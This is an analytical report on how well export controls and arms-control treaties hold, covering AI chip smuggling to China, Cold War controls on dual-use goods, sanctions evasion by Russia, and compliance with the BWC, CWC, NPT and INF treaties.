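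The headline penalties are a poor measure of this risk. By Gerut's count, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in the year to May 2026 over semiconductor technology sent to China. Applied Materials accounts for $252 million, and Cadence, which makes chip-design software, for $140 million (a $95 million penalty and a $45 million forfeiture). Together they make up more than nine tenths of the total, and neither case involved finished AI chips.

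### How much enforcement there is

Export enforcement has a small budget for its task. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, puts federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million in 2025. He contrasts it with the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case, which would pay for about twenty years of enforcement at the 2025 rate. The comparison overstates his point, because enforcement needs enough people to make getting caught likely, not a budget as large as the trade it polices.

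Congress gave BIS an extra $44 million for 2026, and Morrison Foerster puts the increase at 23%. If both figures refer to the same rise, the bureau's total budget grew from about $191 million to about $235 million. This pays for licensing as well as enforcement, and covers all the goods BIS controls, from chips to machine tools.

The Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 posts for 2027. According to Gerut, that would double the export control workforce, so there must be around 540 people now. The 2026 money pays for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. These posts may matter more than the total, since someone has to visit the warehouse where an exporter says its chips have gone.

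More staff will take time to have an effect. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, told Gerut that most investigations take years. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023. Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027, almost four years later, and by then the chips will have done much of their useful work. A smuggler has reason to discount a punishment that far away, although Becker's basic formula has no term for delay.

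### Lawful ways around the controls

Chinese companies have also obtained a great deal of computing power without breaking American law. The clearest examples are Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, which met the first limits because Nvidia slowed their links to other chips while keeping most of the arithmetic speed. In the year before BIS extended the limits to cover them, Chinese companies bought enough H800s for advanced work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them.

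The H800 sales avoided the rule legally, so nobody had to hide them. They would not have appeared in a count of illegal exports in early 2023, although they undid much of what the rule was meant to achieve. BIS could see the loophole and close it, which is harder with smuggling, but each redesigned chip gave Chinese buyers months of legal supply.

Chinese companies have probably obtained more computing power by renting chips abroad than by smuggling them. ChinaTalk estimates that about a million H100-equivalents are available to them in foreign data centres, more than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggled chips. A rented chip in Malaysia can train a model as well as a smuggled one in Shanghai, but renting is less secure for the user, because the owner can keep records of who used the chip and a government can later order the owner to cut the customer off.

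American law was slow to deal with chip rental because export controls developed around goods that cross borders. In January 2026, BIS began adding remote-access conditions to licences for the older chips it was willing to let China buy. The same month, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over access to chips through the internet. BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies went further. It applies to chip exports, so it should affect new data centres more than those that already have their hardware.

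Chinese-owned companies can also buy chips inside the United States. Burnham points out that American export law does not prevent these purchases because it is meant to stop technology from leaving the country. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned firms in the US that had obtained Nvidia chips, and that some of these firms had then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. The purchase may be lawful even if a later export is illegal, so investigators must find out what happened in between.

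### What has tightened, and whether it has worked

The most important recent change is the November 2026 licence requirement for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. In the ALX case, prosecutors say shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore left with valid-looking papers because neither destination needed a licence at the time. Officials could find the deception only afterwards. Exporters must now get a licence before the chips leave, unless the buyer is an American company.

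This corrects the timing problem in the Super Micro case, but officials will still have to judge whether a buyer is genuine partly from documents that the buyer provides. A list of countries can also push the trade to countries that are not on it. Japan is not listed, and the substitute buyer in the Shao allegations was a Japanese company.

Taiwan has begun its own prosecutions. In August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 590 chips, a tiny part of the estimated trade. The case matters more because Taiwanese prosecutors can act against people and warehouses that American police can't reach directly. American prosecutors say Chang, for example, lives in Taiwan, and they have not been able to bring him to court.

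Nvidia said on 30 November that it would appoint a new compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board, according to EconoTimes. Reporting to the board is useful because an officer who answered only to the chief executive could come under pressure from him, as compliance staff at Super Micro allegedly did from a director. The officer's effectiveness will depend on whether they can refuse a large sale without being overruled.

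There is little sign yet that tighter enforcement has reduced smuggling. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, but most of the prosecutions came late in that period or after it, and the licence rule is only weeks old. A rise in the price of smuggled chips in China would be better evidence of reduced supply than the number of indictments, but prices are now harder to interpret because some buyers can lawfully buy H200s instead.

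### The argument over tracking and licences

Nvidia maintains that smuggling is already not worth the risk. A spokesperson told Gerut that the company provides no service or support for diverted systems, and called existing enforcement "rigorous and effective". The point about support has some force, because large clusters break down often and need expert repair. But the claim that enforcement is effective is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate, or with buyers paying up to double for unsupported chips. Greg Thomas told Gerut that smuggling persists because "the money is just too good", though his firm, ChainSentry, monitors the grey market for semiconductors and so has an interest in closer surveillance.

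Critics of wider licensing say that it slows American sales and annoys friendly governments. BIS gave similar reasons when it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025. Its November 2026 rule partly addresses these concerns by covering five countries and exempting American buyers. Congress raised another objection in the 2018 export control law, where it noted that controls by one country work less well on widely available goods. This is a serious problem for controls on the cheap chips found in Russian missiles, but less so for controls on the best AI processors, which very few companies can make.

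The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. According to Gerut, the bill was still before Congress in May 2026, so it placed no duty on chipmakers.

One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signed message and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves less, because ordinary network delays can cause one.

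Nvidia has argued that hidden controls in its chips, such as a remote off switch, would give hackers and hostile states a way in. Supporters of location checks reply that these checks work by timing a message and don't need an off switch. That seems right, but the chip would still need a secure key and software that its owner couldn't tamper with, and foreign customers might distrust even limited tracking.

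Such a check would have suited the August 2025 audit, because a non-working replica can't respond to a message. It would do nothing about rental, where the chip is where its owner says it is but the customer is in China.

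## Did earlier export controls on civilian goods with military uses hold?

False customers, shipments routed through third countries and late inspections weakened export controls long before AI chips were smuggled. From 1950, the United States and its allies tried to keep dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, from the Soviet Union and its partners. They worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in Paris.

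### CoCom and its leaks

CoCom kept three lists of restricted goods, covering nuclear items, weapons and dual-use technology. Every member had to agree before an item went on a list, and any member could block another's request to sell a listed item as an exception. But the committee could not punish anyone. According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989), CoCom was a "gentlemen's agreement" without a treaty, and it had about a dozen permanent staff and a yearly budget of roughly $500,000. Each government licensed and policed its own exporters.

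The best evidence of leakage comes from Soviet documents that a KGB officer, code-named Farewell, passed to French intelligence. According to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, these papers indicate that Soviet agencies met more than 3,500 requests for specific hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980. The Soviets estimated that about 70% of what they acquired in the West was under export control.

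That 70% is the controlled share of what the Soviets obtained. It is not a leakage rate, because nobody knows what share of the controlled goods they wanted they failed to get. The total also includes documents and what spies obtained, which an honest exporter could not have prevented. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) reports that American intelligence believed the "overwhelming share" of militarily significant technology reached the Soviets through clandestine or illegal channels. This suggests that CoCom had closed much of the lawful route and that the Soviets had found ways around the controls.

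### The Toshiba and Kongsberg sale

In the early 1980s, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links looked for machines that could cut smooth propellers, which make submarines quieter and so harder to find. CoCom banned the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes of movement.

Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company that Toshiba half owned, sold the Soviets four nine-axis milling machines in 1981 for $17.4 million and four five-axis machines in 1983 for $10.7 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied computer controls and software. Both firms applied for and received their governments' permission, but Toshiba Machine had described its product as a two-axis model, and Kongsberg said its controls were for that simpler machine. Toshiba Machine's false description was enough because Japanese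 officials largely trusted companies to fill in licence applications truthfully, as the National Academies explain.

Two accounts exist of how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of the small trading company that had made the introduction tried to blackmail his colleagues and then wrote to CoCom. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change to the sale. Both may be true, and neither involves a licensing officer or an inspector. A law firm that Toshiba hired to investigate found disguised machines, silenced whistleblowers and burned records, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. According to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, Norway admitted violations in early 1987 and Japan had done so by July, about six years after the first sale.

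Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, a ban that King's College London values at more than $100 million. The company's president and two executives of its parent company resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

Toshiba Machine gained about $28 million in sales from the deal and lost at least $100 million in sales because of it. If its profit margin was similar on both, a rough calculation with Becker's formula shows that the deal would have lost money on average once the chance of punishment passed about 28%. The managers went ahead, so they presumably thought discovery unlikely or expected a milder penalty. They had some reason to think so. Norwegian police later found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years,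 compared with Toshiba Machine's eight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

In response to the scandal, Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five, and in 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. These measures could not undo the sale. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion. That range is too wide to rely on, but even the lowest estimate is more than thirty times what Toshiba Machine was paid.

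### Khan's suppliers and the gaps in national law

Toshiba Machine had to lie because Japan had a law against what it was doing, but many of the companies that supplied Abdul Qadeer Khan faced no such law. Khan was a metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. While working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s, he had taken designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. From the late 1980s until 2003, he and a network of private businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. These states wanted a military advantage, and the suppliers mostly wanted money.

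The network spread its work across countries so that each step fell into a gap in somebody's law:

- A Malaysian engineering firm made centrifuge parts for Libya when Malaysia had no comprehensive law on strategic exports.
- Dealers moved goods through Dubai's free-trade zones, where officials rarely checked what was passing through or where it was going next.
- Many countries controlled goods leaving their own territory but not brokers who lived there and arranged sales between two other countries.
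- Some components fell just below the technical specifications on control lists, so a supplier could ship them without a licence even from a country with good laws.

Malaysia had so few export rules in 2002 that its exporters would have had a very high compliance rate. American and British intelligence services exposed the A. Q. Khan network by penetrating it. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. In April 2004, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports, transit and brokering of materials for weapons of mass destruction. Malaysia passed its own export control law in 2010.

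### Why Wassenaar is weaker than a single enforcer

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and now has 42 members. They agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each decides for itself which licences to grant. Members cannot veto each other's sales, as CoCom members could. If one government refuses a licence and another approves essentially the same sale, the second generally only has to notify the other members.

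Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and China is not. The arrangement's control lists change only by consensus, so Russia can block new entries. Since 2022, the United States and several allies have introduced controls on new technologies without going through the arrangement.

When each country enforces export controls separately, smugglers can buy from the country with the weakest enforcement. Suppose that ten countries make the same product, that nine of them catch half of all illegal exports, and that the tenth catches 5%. The average detection rate is 45.5%, but a smuggler who can choose where to buy will go to the tenth country and face a rate of 5%. A single enforcer could move inspectors there, but under Wassenaar only the tenth government can do so, and it has little reason to. It would pay for the inspections and lose the sales, while most of the security benefit would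 go to other countries. National licensing offices therefore face the prisoners' dilemma shown in the payoff table.

The US has partly filled this gap by enforcing controls abroad. Its rules cover some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and its Treasury can threaten foreign banks that handle forbidden trade. The controls on Russia show the extent of these powers.

### The controls on Russia since 2022

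After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States, Britain, Japan and other countries banned many exports to Russia. The bans covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value, according to *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025).

Because nobody can watch thousands of product codes equally closely, the EU, US, UK and Japan agreed on a list of common high-priority items, 50 types of goods found in Russian weapons or needed to make them. Integrated circuits are in the top tier. Lower tiers cover radio equipment, other electronic components, bearings and optical parts, equipment for making and testing electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools. The list helps exporters, banks and customs officers decide where to look first. IISS's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025) credits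 the list with improving company and government checks on goods that had not seemed sensitive before, though enforcement gaps remain.

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, but researchers obtained transaction records from its customs service up to the end of 2023. Egorov and colleagues used them to compare banned imports with permitted ones before and after the invasion of Ukraine, which removes the effect of anything that hit both groups alike, such as a general fall in demand. Imports of a banned product from a country that had banned it fell by 55% relative to permitted trade. Imports of the same products from countries friendlier to Russia rose by nearly 150%. Imports of banned products from all sources fell by 27%, so rerouting and substitution replaced about half of the direct loss.

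Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, examined whether sanctioned European goods were reaching Russia through exports declared for Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. These countries share a customs union with Russia, and European goods on their way there can cross Russian territory. The study simultaneously compared sanctioned goods with other goods, the months before the sanctions with the months after, and exports to these three countries with exports to the rest of the world. European exports of sanctioned goods to the three rose by an extra 20% to 45%. About half of the abnormal trade never appeared in the import records of the declared destination.

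The detour replaced only about 10% of the sanctioned goods that Europe had stopped sending to Russia directly, but it replaced a much larger share of hundreds of individual products. This difference may explain why researchers disagree about Central Asia. The Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute finds little evidence of large-scale diversion through the customs union, while bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* describes rising flows of some high-priority goods in 2025.

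Trade records by country miss goods that never pass through a sanctioning country, such as an American-branded phone made in China and sold by a dealer in Dubai. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) therefore traced Western trademarks in Russian customs records. Direct sales of Western-branded goods to Russia fell by about 70%. For industrial and dual-use goods, dealers in neutral countries replaced about a fifth of the loss, and other brands replaced another 23% to 40%.

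Egorov and colleagues found much less of this switching. In their data, rerouted shipments account for almost all of the growth in banned products from friendly countries, and about two thirds of that growth is in goods made in the sanctioning countries. The disagreement matters because reselling a German machine to Russia probably breaks German controls, while selling a Chinese one may be legal. Different methods may partly explain the disagreement, since the trademark study's figures for switching compare total trade in 2021 and 2023 and so include the general growth in Russia's trade with China, which Egorov and colleagues filter out.

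### How much did Russia's imports recover?

The most recent figures come from KSE Institute's quarterly *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*. The first edition (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that Russia's imports of high-priority items fell to well under half of their pre-invasion average straight after the controls began. Chinese supplies had started a partial recovery by late 2022. The July edition (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) has usable data up to about October 2025. By then, China's share of the trade had risen from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%, and direct sales from the sanctioning countries had almost disappeared.

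Other researchers report a much fuller recovery. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, checked whether neutral countries had made up for lost supplies of each product. A paper from Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, put high-priority imports in 2023 at $12.5 billion, according to a summary in FREE Policy Briefs.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egorov and colleagues | All banned products, to the end of 2023 | About half of the direct loss replaced |
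| Chupilkin and colleagues | Sanctioned industrial goods, by brand, 2023 | About 60% of the direct loss replaced |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | High-priority product codes, by quantity, 2023 | 73% of codes fully replaced |
| FREE Policy Briefs | High-priority items, by value, 2023 | 2% below pre-war imports |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | High-priority items, by reported value, to late 2025 | More than half lost for an extended period |

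Emlinger and Lefebvre's 73% gives a rarely traded bearing the same weight as a mass-market chip, so it is a poor guide to total trade. The last two rows are harder to reconcile, because both measure the value of the same kind of goods. KSE's 2026 figures depend on reports from exporting countries, which have a reason to hide sales to Russia. Risinger and colleagues compared such reports with transaction records and found substantial underreporting, apparently by China and Hong Kong in particular. The true fall is therefore probably less than half. But $12.5 billion also buys fewer goods than it did. If prices had risen by a quarter, a 2% fall in the value of imports would mean about 22% fewer goods.

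The controls also held better for some goods than for others. Russia struggled to replace the advanced circuits it had bought through the Netherlands, even after Hong Kong became its main source. But Dutch sales had tripled to $63 million in December 2021, apparently because Russia was stockpiling. Machine tools are the only tier of goods that Russia imports more of than before the war. In slides, KSE Institute (2026) identifies 157 machines from one Japanese manufacturer, DMG Mori, in Russia's military industry. Some may have arrived before the controls, because machine tools last for decades.

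A US threat of sanctions seems to have reduced India's sales of some electronics to Russia. Monthly sales of one tier of electronics rose from between $1 million and $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. In July, the US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks that they could face sanctions for handling payments for such goods. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to this threat. The timing is consistent with their explanation, although sales kept rising for a month after the warning. The same threat is less credible against China, which supplies most of the trade. According to The Moscow Times (2026), European governments hesitate to impose major sanctions on China because they fear economic retaliation.

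### Evasion as a cost

Defenders of export controls argue that even leaky ones make the buyer pay more and wait longer. Emlinger and Lefebvre go further and say that, with a few exceptions, sanctions by only some countries cannot reasonably aim to stop imports altogether. On this view, evasion is part of how the control works, because detours and middlemen cost money.

Chinese export prices to Russia rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sent elsewhere, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, which reports on a Bank of Finland study. That study, Korhonen and Simola's *From sanctions to price surges* (2025), concludes that the sanctions have limited Russia's access to goods. In its example of ball bearings, reported by Fortune (2025), China's sales to Russia rose by 76% in value but fell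 by 13% in quantity, so the price per bearing roughly doubled. The price of tapered roller bearings nearly quadrupled. Emlinger and Lefebvre use these same bearings as an example of a product that Russia fully replaced, but their chart shows import values in dollars. With the price nearly four times as high, those values could have risen even if Russia imported fewer bearings.

The size of the premium depends heavily on which prices are compared. Risinger and Hilgenstock find that in 2025 Russia paid Chinese suppliers about 300% more than their other customers did, or four times the price. Yet across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above the world price for most of the war. Both figures can be true. Suppose a Chinese part costs other buyers $10 and Russia $40, while the world average for that kind of part, including expensive German ones, is $30. Russia's premium is then 300%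 by the first measure and 33% by the second. Russia was already paying China extra in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions, so the controls did not cause the whole gap.

The trademark study reduces the quality problem by following brands, and estimates the extra increase for Western-branded goods at about 25%. These goods made up roughly a third of Russia's imports by then, so the extra increase adds less than a tenth to the total import bill.

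Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of the general rise in Russian import prices to wider profit margins, but their regressions give a different picture for high-priority goods from neutral countries. They estimate that the price of these goods on leaving the exporting country rose by about 45% and that the ratio of the price on arrival in Russia to that export price rose by 53%, which together amount to a 122% rise in the arrival price. They treat the 53% as transport and insurance, but it seems a lot for shipping small electronics and may include middlemen's cuts.

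Higher prices do not necessarily mean fewer weapons. If a hypothetical $1 million missile contains $5,000 of foreign electronics, quadrupling the price of the electronics adds 1.5% to the missile's cost, which an army at war will pay. The argument that higher costs limit production is stronger for factories, which buy expensive machines and large volumes of parts. Egorov and colleagues found that Russian firms that had relied on goods later banned lost about 14% of their revenue compared with similar firms, and about 20% in science and technology. The losses lasted through 2022 and 2023, and firms that had done military procurement work also lost revenue. These losses are better evidence of harm than any price index, although they cannot show how many missiles Russia failed to build.

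The delay was fairly short. Dealers in neutral countries began taking over sales of Western brands in the second month of sanctions, and their share levelled off by mid-2023. Russia therefore had several months of severe shortage, followed by a longer period in which supplies were more expensive and probably worse. The overall premium appears to have fallen in the latest data, possibly because the new supply routes have become cheaper to run.

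When a control makes goods scarce, the high premium also gives smugglers a stronger reason to supply them. The premium matters more to buyers when the goods are a large share of their costs. Paying double for a chip worth a few dollars barely changes the cost of a missile, but paying double for AI chips substantially raises the cost of a data centre.

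## Have states kept treaties that limit weapons technology?

The Soviet Union kept a missile treaty that gave inspectors access, but broke a biological weapons treaty that had no inspections. In 1987, it signed the missile treaty, agreeing to destroy a whole class of missiles while American inspectors watched. That same year, a secret Soviet complex could make 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week, although the country had belonged to the treaty banning biological weapons since 1975. Because both cases involve the same government, they are better evidence about the effect of inspections than a comparison between different countries would be. However, the difference in compliance may not be due to inspections alone, since missiles are also far easier to count than germs.

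### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. It has never had an inspection body. In December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told members that the treaty still offers no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

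The Soviet Union was already developing biological weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Between 1969 and 1971, its leaders had decided to start a much larger programme that would use genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug company. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military and 47 non-military facilities, and about 70,000 staff, some 40,000 of whom worked for Biopreparat.

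The staff figures come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, who defected in 1992. His book *Biohazard* describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Nobody has been able to check his totals against the official files, which remain secret. Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed other former employees, but even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to know about top-level decisions.

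The first strong clue came in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. He revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop, but Russian officials have since gone back to denying it.

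Fear that the United States was cheating played some part in the Soviet decision. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and let journalists watch it destroy its stocks. When a Soviet delegation visited a former American weapons site in 1972, its leader complained that the tour was superficial. The KGB told Biopreparat scientists that the Americans were still making biological weapons in secret. Regular inspections might have disproved this claim, but they might not have changed the policy. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew the American programme had ended, and that generals and scientists who wanted funds had reasons to exaggerate the threat.

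### Chemical weapons: declared and undeclared

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members declare their stockpiles and factories. OPCW inspectors check the declarations, watch the stockpiles being destroyed and visit civilian chemical plants. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

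Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all of it. The two largest owners, Russia and the United States, missed the final deadline of 2012, finishing in 2017 and 2023 respectively. Both reported their delays openly and blamed cost and technical difficulty, so these breaches fit Chayes and Chayes's view that states often fail to comply for lack of money or time.

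Syria's breaches do not fit that view. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It then gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. Investigators also blamed the government for several chlorine attacks. Inspectors could not have removed chlorine from the country because it has many civilian uses, such as purifying water. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW reported that more than a hundred sites might have been part of the weapons programme, several times as many as Assad had declared.

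In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2020, laboratories in several countries found an agent of the same family in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks. Because the quantities were tiny, compliance still looks almost perfect when measured by tonnage.

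### Counting nuclear violations

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from acquiring them. Those other members must accept safeguards, a system of records and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's governing board has found six of these states in breach of their safeguards agreements.

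| Country | First finding | How the breach came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Inspections forced on Iraq after its defeat in the Gulf War, with help from a defector |
| Romania | 1992 | A new government disclosed its predecessor's secret experiment |
| North Korea | 1993 | IAEA samples contradicted the country's declaration |
| Libya | 2004 | Western intelligence, and the seizure of centrifuge parts at sea |
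| Iran | 2005 | An exiled opposition group revealed a hidden enrichment plant |
| Syria | 2011 | Israel bombed an undeclared reactor in 2007 |

Six states are about 3% of the roughly 185 members without nuclear weapons. This figure is a minimum, and it depends partly on politics. In 2004 and 2005, the agency reported that South Korea and Egypt had failed to declare nuclear experiments, but the board did not formally find either in non-compliance. The 3% is also a share of all these members, including many that never wanted a bomb.

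The last column is less reassuring. The first discovery came from ordinary safeguards work only in North Korea's case. North Korea said it had separated plutonium once, but chemical analysis of the samples indicated that it had done so at least three times.

Iraq's programme exposed the main weakness of the early system. Inspectors checked that declared nuclear material was still in place but rarely looked for undeclared material or buildings. They regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre and found its accounts in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same site. After 1991, the IAEA began using satellite images and tips from national intelligence agencies, and wiping surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium and plutonium, which are very hard to clean away.

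In 1997, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that makes states declare more of their nuclear activity and gives inspectors access to more places at short notice. About 140 states have brought it into force. Joining is voluntary, however, and Iran stopped applying its version in 2021.

According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This conclusion depends on when a country's membership ends. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, using plutonium from a programme it had begun as a member. The other members have never settled whether it left. According to Ford, officials at treaty conferences kept North Korea's name plate behind the chair's desk to avoid either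 displaying it or throwing it away.

### Did the treaty itself make a difference?

The self-selection that von Stein found among IMF members also affects the NPT, because membership brought help with nuclear energy even to governments that had never wanted a bomb. Of thirteen statistical studies of the treaty done by 2016, six linked it to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant link.

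In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from existing differences between members and non-members. They used countries' measured characteristics to estimate how likely each was to ratify the treaty. They then matched members with non-members that had looked similarly likely to join, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, the probability that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

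Matching can only balance what researchers can measure, and governments have good reason to hide that they want a bomb. If one of two similar-looking governments secretly wants one and therefore stays out of the treaty, the treaty will appear to have caused a difference that already existed. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, and CSIS considers theirs the most credible statistical estimate so far. Their estimate makes a real effect likely, but the size of that effect is much less certain than reporting it to two decimal places implies.

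### From inspected missiles to a broken treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles and stationed more outside one of the other's missile factories. The right to inspect ended in 2001, after which each side relied on its own satellites and spies.

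The United States says that in 2008 Russia began testing the 9M729, a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. By the American account, Russia first fired it more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, a test the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal on its own, but according to the United States, the two kinds of test together let Russia develop a missile that could fly more than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which the treaty banned.

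In 2014 American officials publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, and the other NATO members supported the accusation in 2018. Russia replied that the missile's range was under 500 kilometres and that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and within three weeks tested a missile of a kind the treaty had banned. American officials had also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles without limit, so competition with China was part of the incentive to leave.

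It is unclear whether longer inspections would have saved the treaty. Inspectors could visit only agreed sites, and American intelligence detected the missile without inspections. Detection gave Washington a reason to complain and eventually to leave, but it didn't bring Russia back into compliance.

### When inspection gives away too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that even honest states often refuse inspections that would catch cheating, because an inspector looking for banned weapons also learns other things, such as where a base is weak or how few shells are in stock.

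In their model, country B might build a weapon, and country A offers it some benefit for holding back. If both sides value the near future about as much as the present, B keeps its promise when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest benefit A can offer, G is what B would gain from having the weapon instead of being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the benefit B could lose, multiplied by the chance that A discovers the cheating. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating.

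With invented values of 10 for S, 30 for G, 1 for k and 20% for λ, the right side is 5 and the left is 2 + 8τ, so A must be able to detect cheating at least 37.5% of the time. If B could build the weapon faster, with λ at 30% and everything else the same, the required detection rate would rise to about 71%. Satellites and spies alone may be enough to reach 37.5%, in which case the two countries need no inspectors.

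Inspections can raise τ further, but B will not accept them if they would tempt A to attack. Suppose that any inspection able to detect more than 60% of cheating would also show A how to defeat B. The two sides could still make a deal on the slower weapon, with inspections that detect between 37.5% and 60% of cheating. No deal on the faster weapon would be possible, because A would need 71% detection to be reassured and B could not safely allow more than 60%. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger the two sides could always find a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

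In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) negotiations of the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept such visits to its own secret plants. The talks succeeded after American officials narrowed the plan to one factory on each side and devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide. Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces, partly because they would have shown how little ammunition it had.

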